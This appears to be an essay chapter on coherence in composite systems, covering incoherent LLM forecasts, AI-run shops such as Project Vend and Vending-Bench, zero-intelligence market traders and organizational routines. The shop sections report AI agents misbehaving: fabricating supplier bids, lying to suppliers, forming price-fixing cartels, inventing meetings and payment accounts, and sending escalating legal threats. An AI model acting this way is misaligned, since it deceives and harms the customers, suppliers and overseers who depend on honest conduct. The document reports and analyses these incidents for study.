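Many systems send each part of a question to a different component. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) shows how the combined answers can break the rules of probability even when every component obeys them. Suppose one component gives the Republican a 0.6 chance of winning an election, and another gives the Democrat a 0.6 chance. If exactly one of them must win, the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. A system that bet at these probabilities would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the Republican won and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the Democrat won. It would spend $1.20 and get back $1 whoever won.

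Kotawala measures how incoherent a forecast is by its distance from the nearest coherent one. For an event and its negation, coherent pairs of probabilities add up to 1, such as (0.7, 0.3), and they form a straight line on a graph. The nearest point on that line to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), at a distance of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. The repair, called *projection*, replaces a pair with the nearest coherent one. It subtracts half the excess over 1 from each number, so 0.8 and 0.4 become 0.7 and 0.3. With more than two outcomes, it subtracts an equal share of the excess from each, unless that would make a probability negative.

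To find out how common the fault is, Kotawala had four mid-sized models forecast groups of linked questions, then made each model's own forecasts coherent. A program assigned each question at random to one of the models and assembled their answers into 1,876 combined forecasts.

| Relation between the questions | Combined forecasts with a fault |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of several outcomes will happen | 94% |
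| One outcome is the negation of the other | 66% |
| One event is "A or B" | 43% |
| One event is "A and B" | 33% |

These figures include even tiny faults, so the average distance is more informative. It ranged from 0.058 for "A and B" to 0.118 for questions with several outcomes. Stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 with its reasoning turned off, reduced the 0.118 to 0.072, but almost 98% of their combined forecasts still had some fault. Differences between models caused only part of the distance. When all four components were separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, 22% to 60% of the average distance remained, depending on the relation.

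The components lacked information about one another's questions. In the worst case, four components each estimated the chance that a different sector would produce the year's largest stock market launch by a US AI start-up. Their answers were 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71, which add up to 2.5. It helped to list all the outcomes in each prompt and state that the probabilities must add up to 1, but more than half of the forecasts tested were still at least moderately incoherent, with a distance above 0.05. Giving each component web search results made the average slightly worse.

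Kotawala also asked another language model to reconcile the answers. On 100 groups of outcomes, this reduced the average distance from 0.214 to 0.028, but 15 groups stayed above 0.05 and seven became less coherent. The reconciling model had to infer from the text how the questions were connected, and its output was not constrained to satisfy that connection. It could also make nearly coherent answers worse. Projection removed the incoherence, down to rounding error, in about a millisecond and without another call to a model. However, it was given the connection as an explicit equation, which Kotawala acknowledges was an advantage.

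A language model can do as well as projection if it has more freedom and can make more calls to the components. When GPT-5.5 acted as a planner that could keep consulting the components before submitting a forecast, none of its 200 forecasts had a fault, but it made roughly seven times as many calls. This matters when the questions are written in free text, because projection cannot start until someone or something has identified how the questions are connected.

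Simple averaging also works if it is practical for every component to forecast every outcome. The coherent forecasts (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) average to (0.6, 0.4), which still adds up to 1. Averaging preserves sums but not products, which is why it failed for GDP. With four components, averaging needs four times as many forecasts.

### A coherent answer can still be wrong

Projection usually makes forecasts somewhat more accurate as well as coherent. If the true probabilities are coherent, the nearest coherent forecast is always closer to them than the faulty one. In Kotawala's tests, accuracy improved on three of the four relations but not on "A or B" questions, perhaps because some recorded outcomes broke the logical relation. The practical benefit also depends on how people use the forecasts. Bettors who spread their money in proportion to the forecasts gained a geometric average of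 about 18% per bet from projection, while those whose betting rules already corrected for incoherence gained less than 1%.

The improvement can be small compared with the error that remains. If the true chances in the election were 0.9 and 0.1, the original forecast of (0.6, 0.6) would be 0.58 away from them and the repaired forecast would be 0.57 away. Coherence also doesn't determine which repair to make. For the four start-up sectors, projection reduces the first probability from 0.39 to about 0.015, while dividing all four numbers by their total reduces it to about 0.16. Both results are coherent, but one is about ten times the other, and choosing between them requires knowledge of start-ups.

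As in the voting experiments, adding models does not supply that knowledge if they all make the same errors. In *STRIVE* (2026), a test of how well language models judge plausibility, all 11 judges got the same five of 30 items wrong.

Letting the models exchange arguments may help more than projection, which only adjusts their numbers, because discussion can bring in a fact or an argument that changes an answer. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), models from three families discussed their estimates on tasks that included reviewing research papers and forecasting sports results. The group's error was lower after discussion than when independent answers were simply combined, and the models' individual judgements also improved. The researchers attribute part of this to diversity among the models.

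## A shop run by a language model

In the spring of 2025 Anthropic put a language model in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. Unlike the hypothetical gamblers who could profit from a game program's ratings or from mismatched election forecasts, the shop's customers could take real money from an inconsistent agent, and many of them tried.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop's first month or so. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, restocked it and acted as wholesaler. The agent, which staff nicknamed Claudius, consisted of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and a scaffold that let it search the web, email the wholesaler, set prices and talk to customers on Slack. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. It was instructed to make a profit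 and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Claudius found suppliers quickly and refused requests for harmful material, but it lost money. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without research and sold cubes for less than it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Customers talked it into offering discount codes, and it gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees", Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

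The agent also began to write as if it were human. On March 31 it described a conversation with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked, and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded a meeting with security that never took place, where it supposedly learned that the confusion was an April Fool's joke, and after that it returned to normal. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered.

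### Ignorance, gullibility and inconsistency

Suppose a shop buys a cube for $80 and sells it for $60. It is back to having no cube but has $20 less, like the victim of a money pump. But an agent with coherent preferences would make the same trades if it wrongly thought the cube had cost $50. To tell incoherence from ignorance, someone would have to show the agent the true cost and see whether it still sold at $60.

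Most of Claudius's mistakes look more like ignorance or gullibility than circular preferences.

| Mistake | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Selling metal cubes below cost | Ignorance, since it had not looked up the cost |
| Telling customers to pay into an account that it had made up | A false belief |
| Turning down $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a soft drink that costs $15 online | Ignorance of the price, or failure to see the opportunity |
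| Giving discounts and free goods to people who asked | Gullibility, or a priority on pleasing customers |
| Ending discount codes and then bringing them back | Inconsistency, since it already knew the argument against them |

Giving goods away could even be coherent. An agent that ranks pleasing customers above profit will lose money while choosing consistently, though the shop's owner wanted a different ranking. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to agree to requests. The model's return to offering discount codes is better evidence of inconsistency. It did not create a complete money pump, because customers could not sell their purchases back to the shop at full price.

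A case in Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) comes closer. By then the company had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related firms. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "Happy Hour" with everything at $1, and offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. Another customer asked for 1,000 of these credits. The agent first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000. The customer told it to recalculate, and it agreed to $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. By the agent's figures, the customer had $48,987 of credit left after $13 of other orders.

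The agent was selling a dollar of credit for two cents and accepting it back as a full dollar. Anyone allowed to buy credit with credit could have turned $1 into $50, then $2,500, then $125,000. Ignorance of wholesale prices doesn't explain this, because both prices were the agent's own and it used them in the same conversation. After someone asked whether it could afford Happy Hour, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders, which included a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal often helped in this way, so some of the consistency came from employees and well-meaning customers.

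### A new model and a new set of rules

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports on a second phase in which the business did much better. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, neither specially trained to run a shop, and the scaffold changed at the same time.

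| Change to the scaffold | Purpose | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Required procedure for new requests | Check price and delivery time before giving a quote | Among the most effective changes |
| Better web search and a browser | Compare suppliers, prices and delivery dates | The research tools helped a lot |
| Purchase cost always visible in the inventory | Avoid selling stock at a loss | No separate result |
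| Customer records | Keep track of customers, suppliers and orders | No separate result |
| Payment links | Collect money before ordering | No separate result |
| A second agent for custom clothing and gifts | Leave Claudius to sell food and drink | Successful, partly because the roles were clearly separate |
| A supervising agent | Set targets and approve financial decisions | Little help, and possibly harmful |

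The procedure raised quoted prices and lengthened quoted waits, but made both more realistic. Anthropic compares it to bureaucracy, which preserves the lessons of earlier mistakes so that employees don't repeat those mistakes. This suits a model that agrees with a criticism and then forgets it, because the instruction to check is there for every new request. But Anthropic imposed the procedure through prompts, so it worked only as far as the model followed them. The safeguard on purchases was stricter, because Claudius had no access to a payment interface and could not buy anything without a person.

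The supervising agent, a chief executive named Seymour Cash, was supposed to put Claudius under more pressure to perform. It could set goals such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it in a separate Slack channel. After Seymour Cash arrived, Claudius gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items. But Seymour Cash approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these lost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount lost only part of it. Anthropic concludes that the business may have started making money despite Seymour Cash.

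Seymour Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, much as the evaluator of the web applications was too lenient with another model's work. In one message demanding discipline, Seymour Cash put the gap between $2,649.20 in revenue and a $15,000 target at $12,287.25, about $64 too low. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours about "eternal transcendence". More forceful prompts eventually reduced these exchanges.

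### Tricks that still worked

Better prompts also reduced unwise discounts, though by then Anthropic's staff had tired of asking for discounts and moved on to other tricks. One engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January. Seymour Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the market price rose and the customer paying if it fell. The price was not obviously bad for either side, but the contract was illegal under a 1958 US law that bans trading in onion futures. The agents dropped the plan only after another employee told them about the law.

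Claudius was also gullible about facts it could have checked. During a vote on a name for the new chief executive, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted this, then confused naming the agent with choosing a leader and announced that a staff member called Mihir had won the job. The people running the project had to take back control. In another incident, an employee reported shoplifting, and Claudius tried to hire them as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

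Sometimes the scaffold made deception easy. Andon Labs' connection to Slack showed the agents only users' names, so people copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. A more coherent model would have had the same trouble telling the fake account from the real one. No order went through, because a person had to approve the final purchase.

Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test the set-ups from both phases. Futurism describes a test at the newspaper in which a shop agent and a chief executive agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke.

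### Many models in one simulated shop

Andon Labs had begun with a simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). Every model ran in the same simple scaffold, a loop with tools for email, search, notes and stock. The scaffold gave the model the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. Each model started with $500, paid $2 a day to keep its vending machine and had up to 2,000 messages per run. The final score was the value of its cash and unsold goods. Each model played five times, and one person, new to the task, played once.

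| Shopkeeper | Average final value | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human, one attempt | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

The best model beat the human on average, but sold nothing in one of its runs. Many of the failures began when an agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of the expected delivery date, before the goods had arrived. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead declared the business closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime. It answered further prompts with statements such as "The business is dead". In another run, o3-mini began describing its tool calls in words instead of making them, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money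 and sent legal threats whose deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second.

A full context window did not explain these breakdowns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and across nine models the date the memory filled was only weakly correlated with the date sales stopped. GPT-4o mini did worse with a longer memory than with a shorter one. Keeping notes didn't necessarily help either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries but never retrieved them, whereas Anthropic's coding scaffold had each session begin by reading its progress log.

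### Higher profits and new misconduct

A harder version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 set a record in August with an average final balance of $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn far more, roughly $63,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

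Opus 5 fabricated bids from suppliers while setting its record. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5, another Claude model, lied to a supplier about a competing quote and formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs of other business simulations. Unlike Claudius, which had given up profit to please people, these models deceived people to make a profit. The simulation may have encouraged this. Petersson's talk *Vending-Bench* (2026) mentions that Fable considered refusing a refund because the customer was simulated and could not be harmed.

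Better models did not always earn more. In Petersson's ranking, Opus 4.7 came first, GLM-5.2 second and GPT-5.5 third, while the newer Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also found Opus 4.8 less prone to form cartels, with no deceptive or power-seeking behaviour of the kind seen in earlier models. Petersson links the lower score to Anthropic removing a part of the model's training meant to teach business skills. If that is right, some of the earlier model's ability to run a shop came from its training, not only from the scaffold. But Opus 4.8 may have differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways.

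### Which part made the shop better

Project Vend cannot show how much of the improvement came from the scaffold, because Anthropic changed the model, tools and prompts over the same months, customers lost interest in asking for discounts, and staff kept rescuing the agents from bad deals. Even the 80% fall in discounts after Seymour Cash's arrival may have had other causes. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer simulated business test, observes that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails.

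Some smaller effects are easier to trace. The purchase check stopped the $5 MacBook orders regardless of which model the agent used. Showing the agent what its stock cost removed one reason for selling at a loss, though a newer model might have looked up the cost anyway. The agent's eagerness to please, which Anthropic attributes to training, persisted through every change to the scaffold in the second phase.

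Later businesses have the same problem of attribution. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the project had led to AI-run stores and cafés within a year. At a café in Stockholm, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted a customer's request for a 99% discount. Andon Labs replaced it with GPT-5.5, which was harder to manipulate and seemed to do better. But Gemini had managed the opening, when newspaper coverage brought unusual demand. GPT-5.5 also made the mistake of defending the café's opening hours by arguing that there were no sales outside them, when the café had always been closed at those times.

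Petersson describes a way to make fairer comparisons. Andon Labs copies a real business at a chosen moment, including the agent's whole history, and continues the copy in simulation. It used this method to replay a moment when a listener asked an AI-run radio station to play a song associated with Nazi marches. In 25 trials per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never. The same method could compare the old and new scaffolds for Claudius's shop by running both from the same moment with the same model.

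## A market of traders who bid at random

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) kept the rules of a market fixed and replaced the people trading in it with programs that named prices at random. Project Vend lacked this kind of comparison, in which only the traders change. As long as no program could trade at a loss, the market still produced almost all the gains possible from perfect trading.

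### The double auction

In a *double auction*, buyers post bids and sellers post asks at the same time. Many stock exchanges use a version of it. In the laboratory, the experimenter gives each buyer a private value for a unit of an unnamed good and each seller a private cost. If a buyer with a value of $90 pays $80 to a seller with a cost of $50, the buyer earns $10 and the seller $30. Only the highest bid and the lowest ask stand, and any new bid or ask has to improve on them. When a bid and an ask meet or cross, the unit is sold at whichever of the two prices was posted first. All other bids and asks are then cancelled, and trading starts again.

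Economists predict that prices will settle at the *equilibrium price*, where buyers want exactly as many units as sellers will supply. In 1962, Vernon Smith found that people trading this way reach this price quickly, although they don't know one another's values or costs (Duffy 2004, *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*). The usual explanation was that each trader was trying to maximize profit.

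The random traders began as a teaching exercise. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) recalls setting up a course on program trading after many people blamed computers for the 1987 stock market crash. The students wrote trading programs and wanted to compete against one written by their teacher. Gode and Sunder wrote a one-line strategy, and a market consisting only of copies of it did about as well as a market of students. They assumed a bug had caused this and spent months looking for it, but none of the many bugs they found changed the result.

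The published experiment used 12 programs, half of them buyers and half sellers, with prices from 1 to 200. An *unconstrained* trader could name any price in that range. A *constrained* buyer picked a random price no higher than its value, and a constrained seller picked one no lower than its cost. Neither kind had any memory or adjusted to the other traders, so Gode and Sunder called them *zero-intelligence* traders. They compared both kinds with business students, using five sets of values and costs. They measured *allocative efficiency*, which is the traders' total profit as a share of the largest total possible.

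| Traders | Average efficiency | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 97.6% | Settled near equilibrium |
| Random, no trading at a loss | 98.7% | Noisier, but moved toward equilibrium within each trading period |
| Random, unconstrained | 78.3% | Volatile, with no tendency to settle |

Gode and Sunder concluded that human motives and mental abilities had at best a "second-order" effect on efficiency.

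### Three buyers and three sellers

A smaller market shows how this can happen. Three buyers value a unit at $9, $6 and $3, and three sellers have costs of $1, $4 and $7. In the best outcome, the $9 and $6 buyers get units from the $1 and $4 sellers, for a total gain of $15 − $5 = $10. The $3 buyer and the $7 seller do not trade.

If all six name random prices between $0 and $10, and the market stays open long enough, everybody trades. The total gain is then 18 − 12 = $6, or 60% of the maximum, no matter who trades with whom.

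Now suppose nobody may trade at a loss. The $3 buyer can deal only with the $1 seller, and the $7 seller only with the $9 buyer. The traders could still end up with $6, if the $9 buyer dealt with the $7 seller, the $6 buyer with the $4 seller and the $3 buyer with the $1 seller. But this is unlikely, because traders with more to gain can agree on a wider range of prices. When a buyer with value v meets a seller with a lower cost c, and each picks a random price within its limits, the chance that the bid is at least as high as the ask is

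(v − c)² / (2v(10 − c)).

This comes to 40% for the $9 buyer and the $1 seller, but only 7% for the $9 buyer and the $7 seller. The table compares three versions of the market, each open until no more trades are possible.

| Rules | Chance of gaining $10 | Chance of $7 | Chance of $6 | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any price allowed | 0% | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| No losses; buyers and sellers meet in random pairs | 74% | 20% | 6% | 92% |
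| No losses; everyone names a price, and only the highest bid and lowest ask can trade | 92% | 7% | 1% | 98% |

Most of the improvement comes from the no-loss rule. Giving priority to the best bid and ask adds the rest, but it would add nothing without the no-loss rule, since everyone would still trade in the end. Priority can matter more in other markets. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) describes a market with five units on each side where traders could obey the no-loss rule and still achieve only 33% efficiency.

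The example also shows why prices settle. The $9 buyer and the $1 seller are the most likely to trade first, at any price from $1 to $9. After that, only the $6 buyer and the $4 seller can trade, so the next price must fall in the equilibrium range of $4 to $6. Unlike people, the random traders start the next period without having learned anything from the last one.

### Becker's random consumers

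The economist Gary Becker had made a similar argument in 1962 about shoppers who face a given price. Suppose each shopper has $10 and spends a random share of it on apples, with every share equally likely. The average shopper spends $5, which buys five apples at $1 each but only two and a half at $2. Average demand therefore falls as the price rises, although an individual shopper may buy more. For example, someone who spends $2 when apples cost $1 and $9 when they cost $2 goes from two apples to four and a half.

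Peck (2006) writes the average purchase as αI/p, where α is the average share of income spent on the good, I is income and p is the price. A consumer who maximized a standard utility function and always spent half of any income on apples would buy this amount. The average of many random choices therefore fits a single utility function even if no consumer has one. In the hotel example, majority votes instead turned coherent rankings into a cycle. The results differ because a budget limits what each consumer can buy at each price, and nothing comparable limited the votes.

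Becker's summary was that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational". In a passage quoted by the economics blog Fresh Economic Thinking, he points out that demand falling as prices rise supports the view that households are irrational just as well as it supports the common inference that they are rational.

Becker did not explain where prices come from. According to Econlib, an economics website, Israel Kirzner objected in the same year that somebody has to act purposefully for a market to reach equilibrium, because not everyone can accept the going price. Gode and Sunder's traders are a partial answer to this objection, since they set the prices themselves without any purpose.

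### Explaining behaviour by its surroundings

Becker's result and the auction both fit a more general thesis that Debra Satz and John Ferejohn proposed in 1994. Rational-choice theory explains what people do by assuming that they pick whatever best serves their preferences, given their beliefs. Protevi (2016), in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*, summarizes their argument that this need not be a claim about psychology, although most philosophers take it as one. When people's positions tightly constrain them, their environment mainly explains what they do, and the theorist can assign them the interests that go with the position. For example, an economist could predict that a shop with many competitors will not charge double for milk, without knowing anything about the owner's mind.

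The constrained random traders are an extreme case. An economist who assumed they wanted profit would be wrong about every trader and would predict individual bids badly, but would predict the market's total gains almost correctly.

*The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets* (Farmer, Patelli and Zovko, 2005) compared a model of randomly placed orders with data from the London Stock Exchange. According to *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012), the model explained 96% of the variation in the gap between the best bid and the best ask, and 76% of the variation in how fast prices wandered. But the model's main settings, such as how often orders arrive, came from the same exchange. Traders' reasoning may well affect those settings, so the model doesn't show that reasoning is unimportant there.

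### Markets where the price does not settle

In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten (1997) called Gode and Sunder's results "artefacts of their experimental regime". They showed that the average price paid by random traders matches the equilibrium price only when supply and demand are roughly symmetrical. Prices converged in only one of the four market shapes they tested, the one Gode and Sunder had used.

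Suppose every seller has a cost of $4, and there are more sellers than buyers willing to pay that much. Competition should bring the price down to $4. But a seller who picks prices at random asks for anything from $4 to $10, so the average price stays above $4 however long trading goes on. Cliff (2008), in *Market-Based Systems*, uses probability curves to make the general point that the average price can be worked out in advance from the traders' limits, and need not match the equilibrium price when those limits are lopsided.

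The market in this example is still efficient, because every buyer who values a unit at more than $4 eventually gets one, and the total gain is the same whichever seller supplies it. The criticism therefore applies most directly to prices, which determine how the traders divide the gains. The shape of the market can also reduce efficiency, though perhaps not by much. Sunder describes a model with one buyer and one seller who should trade and an unlimited number of others who should not. Even there, random traders achieve about 80% of the possible gains in the worst case.

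Cliff and Bruten's remedy was a slightly cleverer trader they called *zero-intelligence-plus*. It aims for a profit margin and adjusts it after watching other traders. For instance, a seller raises its margin when a unit sells for at least its own asking price, and lowers it when a rival undercuts it. Markets of these traders behaved much more like markets of people. Ladley accepts the improvement but points out that when traders learn, it is harder to tell how much of the result comes from them and how much from the market. Random traders have no strategy, so any order in their market must come from the rules and the limits on their bids.

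Other experiments changed the rules. In *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand*, Brewer, Huang and colleagues replaced each unit as soon as it had changed hands, so the traders with the most to gain never left the market. Random traders' prices then stayed random, while people still found the equilibrium. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* examined the fact that Gode and Sunder's traders all drew new prices after every trade. It reports that without this redrawing, the no-loss rule was no longer enough for an efficient outcome, and learning helped a great deal. The original result depended on a particular set of rules, and intelligent traders can cope with a wider range of them.

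Intelligence also affects who profits. In a 2001 IBM experiment that Cliff describes, people traded against programs. The zero-intelligence-plus programs earned 103% of the profit that theory predicted for them, and the people earned 88%.

### Whether the no-loss rule belongs to the market

The no-loss rule accounts for the whole difference between 78.3% and 98.7%, so it matters whether the rule comes from the market or from the traders. Gode and Sunder called it market discipline, because traders who kept losing money could not settle their accounts. Tubaro argues that turning down a bad deal takes some rationality, and that these traders therefore have more than zero intelligence.

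Tubaro's objection is strong. An exchange can check that a buyer has the money, but in most markets it cannot check what the goods are worth to the buyer. The software in the experiment could do so only because the experimenters had assigned the values. People don't always obey the rule on their own either. Duffy mentions auction experiments in which people bid more than their own stated value. Claudius broke the rule when it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. The scaffold could have enforced the rule in that case, because the purchase price of each cube was recorded.

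The rule also gives every trader a fixed standard. A constrained buyer's bids vary at random, but it never pays more than the good is worth to it, so nobody can run a money pump on it. The experiment shows that an orderly system can come from parts that behave inconsistently. It doesn't show what would happen if the traders had circular preferences, since none of them did.

### A market has no goal

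Economists measure the market by its efficiency, but no part of the auction represents efficiency. Suppose the $3 buyer in the small market buys the $1 seller's unit, and the $9 buyer then buys the $4 seller's. The $6 buyer goes without, and the total gain can no longer exceed $7. Nothing in the auction detects or corrects the loss, whereas in the Fermat project an unproved statement stayed in the graph until an agent proved it. If the traders' values change overnight, the market will move toward a different allocation the next day, with no trace of the old one. Efficiency also doesn't measure who receives the gains.

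The same auction can even move prices away from what a good is worth. Duffy describes laboratory markets for an asset that pays dividends for a fixed number of periods, so its value falls steadily. Inexperienced traders typically bid the price far above that value before it crashes. Duffy and Ünver reproduced these bubbles with programs that bid nearly at random but partly followed the previous period's average price. They had to let the programs bid more than the asset was worth, because a no-loss rule would have made bubbles impossible.

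A market is therefore the weakest kind of coherent system among these cases. It can turn erratic bids into an efficient allocation, but unlike an organization with its own goal, it cannot keep to a purpose when conditions change.

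## Firms and a ship's navigation team

A firm, unlike a market, has managers who set goals and can change course when the firm misses them. But the people who carry out those goals see only part of what is going on, and many want different things. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, explained in *Administrative Behavior* (1947) how such people can still act together consistently. According to *Herbert Simon’s theories of organizations* (2019), the book went through four editions in fifty years as Simon added commentary to the original text.

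Simon started from what he later called *bounded rationality*. People try to choose well, but they have limited time, knowledge and attention, and cannot work out the consequences of every option. They therefore *satisfice*, taking the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. An organization makes each person's choices small enough to handle by supplying most of the *decision premises* (the facts and values a member reasons from), dividing its overall goal into sub-goals for different units, and turning frequent decisions into routines.

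### One order for oak boards

Imagine a chair factory where a buyer has to decide whether to order more oak. Most of the decision reaches the buyer ready-made.

| Premise | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The factory must not run out of wood | The operations manager's sub-goal, which serves the owners' goal of profit |
| The factory uses 250 boards a week | Production records |
| Order 1,000 boards when fewer than 500 are left | A routine, based on deliveries that can take two weeks |
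| Pay no more than $30 a board | The annual budget |
| Buy from one of three approved suppliers | The quality department |

One morning 480 boards are left. The first supplier asks $32 a board. The second asks $29 and can deliver in ten days, so the buyer places the order. The buyer has other things to order that day and doesn't ask the third supplier, who would have charged $27, so the firm pays $2,000 more than it had to. The buyer never thinks about how much profit the owners want. A new buyer with the same premises would probably place much the same order, so the firm's purchasing can stay steady while its staff changes.

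Mistakes persist in the same way. If the factory begins to use 400 boards a week and nobody updates the record, every buyer who follows the routine will order too late.

*Cognition, Distributed*, an encyclopedia article by Hutchins, retells Simon's parable of an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path looks complicated, but it reveals more about the beach than about the ant. Similarly, much of the buyer's behaviour comes from the records and routines around them.

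### Production, sales and a full warehouse

In a 1963 book, Richard Cyert and James March studied firms whose members disagree about what the firm should do. They treated a large firm as a coalition of managers, workers, stockholders, suppliers and others. *A behavioral theory of the firm* (2024), a summary of their theory, lists five goals that firms generally have: production, inventory, market share, sales and profits. In Cyert and March's account, nobody settles how much of one goal the firm should give up for another. They called this the *quasi-resolution of conflict*.

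Firms cope with conflicting goals partly by treating each goal as a minimum to reach, and by leaving each department to deal with its own. Managers also pay *sequential attention to goals*, dealing with one at a time, usually the one the firm has just missed. The contradictions that remain use up *organizational slack*, the resources a firm has beyond what it needs to keep its members cooperating. Slack can be spare staff, generous budgets or extra stock.

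Suppose the chair factory makes 1,000 chairs a week in four models, and customers buy 250 of each. Switching models costs $1,500. The production department may spend only $1,500 a week on switching, so it makes a different model each week. The sales department has promised to ship any model within a day. These targets conflict because a customer may want a model that the factory won't make for another three weeks.

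A stock of 1,500 finished chairs lets both departments succeed. When the factory finishes a week's run of one model, the warehouse holds 750 of that model, 500 of a second, 250 of a third, and none of the model the factory will make next. The managers pay to store these chairs so that they never have to decide how much a fast delivery is worth.

Now suppose the firm runs short of cash and sells half the stock. Customers complain about delays, so the managers let the sales department interrupt production for urgent orders. Three months later, switching costs are over budget, so the managers forbid interruptions and the delays return. Each decision makes sense for the goal the managers are focused on at the time, but the firm has paid to change its methods and paid again to change them back, rather like the victim of a money pump. A firm that can afford this waste can therefore stay in business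 for decades, with steady routines, even though no single ranking fits its choices.

Cyert and March supported the theory with studies of particular firms. In one department store, the staff priced ordinary goods by dividing the cost by 0.6 and rounding to the nearest price ending in 95 cents. A computer program that followed the store's pricing rules predicted 188 of 197 prices to the cent, without any estimate of what customers would pay. Pricing ordinary stock is among the most routine business decisions, so the result is weaker evidence about rare ones, such as whether to open a new store. Later researchers have changed one routine at a time in Cyert and March's simulation of two competing firms. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model*, for example, compares firms that differ only in how readily they react to a particular event, such as pressure to increase production.

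### A position every three minutes

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied a group whose work is easier to follow step by step, the navigation team of a US Navy helicopter carrier. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995), which calls the ship the *Palau*, treats the team as a single computing system. One person can navigate on the open sea, but near land the team has to work out the ship's position too often for one person to keep up. *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996) describes how a team of up to ten people did this on the way into San Diego harbour, usually every three minutes.

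1. A member of the team announces over the intercom that it is time to take bearings.
2. Two *bearing takers*, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks between them. Each sight shows the landmark's direction as a number of degrees, which comes from the ship's gyrocompass.
3. The bearing takers report the numbers to a *recorder*, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
4. The *plotter* uses a tool like a protractor to draw a line on the chart for each bearing. The ship is where the lines meet.
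5. Another sailor measures the depth of the water, and the team periodically compares the result with radar and other instruments.

The team's members compute the ship's position together. A bearing taker turns a view of the shore into three digits and need not know where the ship is. The plotter turns those digits into lines on the chart without looking at the shore. The chart also preserves earlier positions, so nobody has to remember them. Senior members understand all the jobs, but Keller and Bazerman point out that nobody is aware of everything happening at any one moment.

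The three-minute cycle also makes it easy to work out the ship's speed. Three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and a nautical mile is about 2,000 yards, so a ship that covers 100 yards in three minutes is making about one knot. If it covers 1,500 yards, a navigator who knows the rule can see at once that its speed is 15 knots. For other intervals, such as when the ship covers 4,000 yards in seven minutes, navigators lay a ruler across a printed chart with scales for distance, time and speed, and read off about 17 knots. Hutchins argues that such tools replace a person's arithmetic rather than strengthen it. The person lines things up and reads a scale, which people do well, and the tools rule out mistakes in algebra.

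### How the team caught its errors

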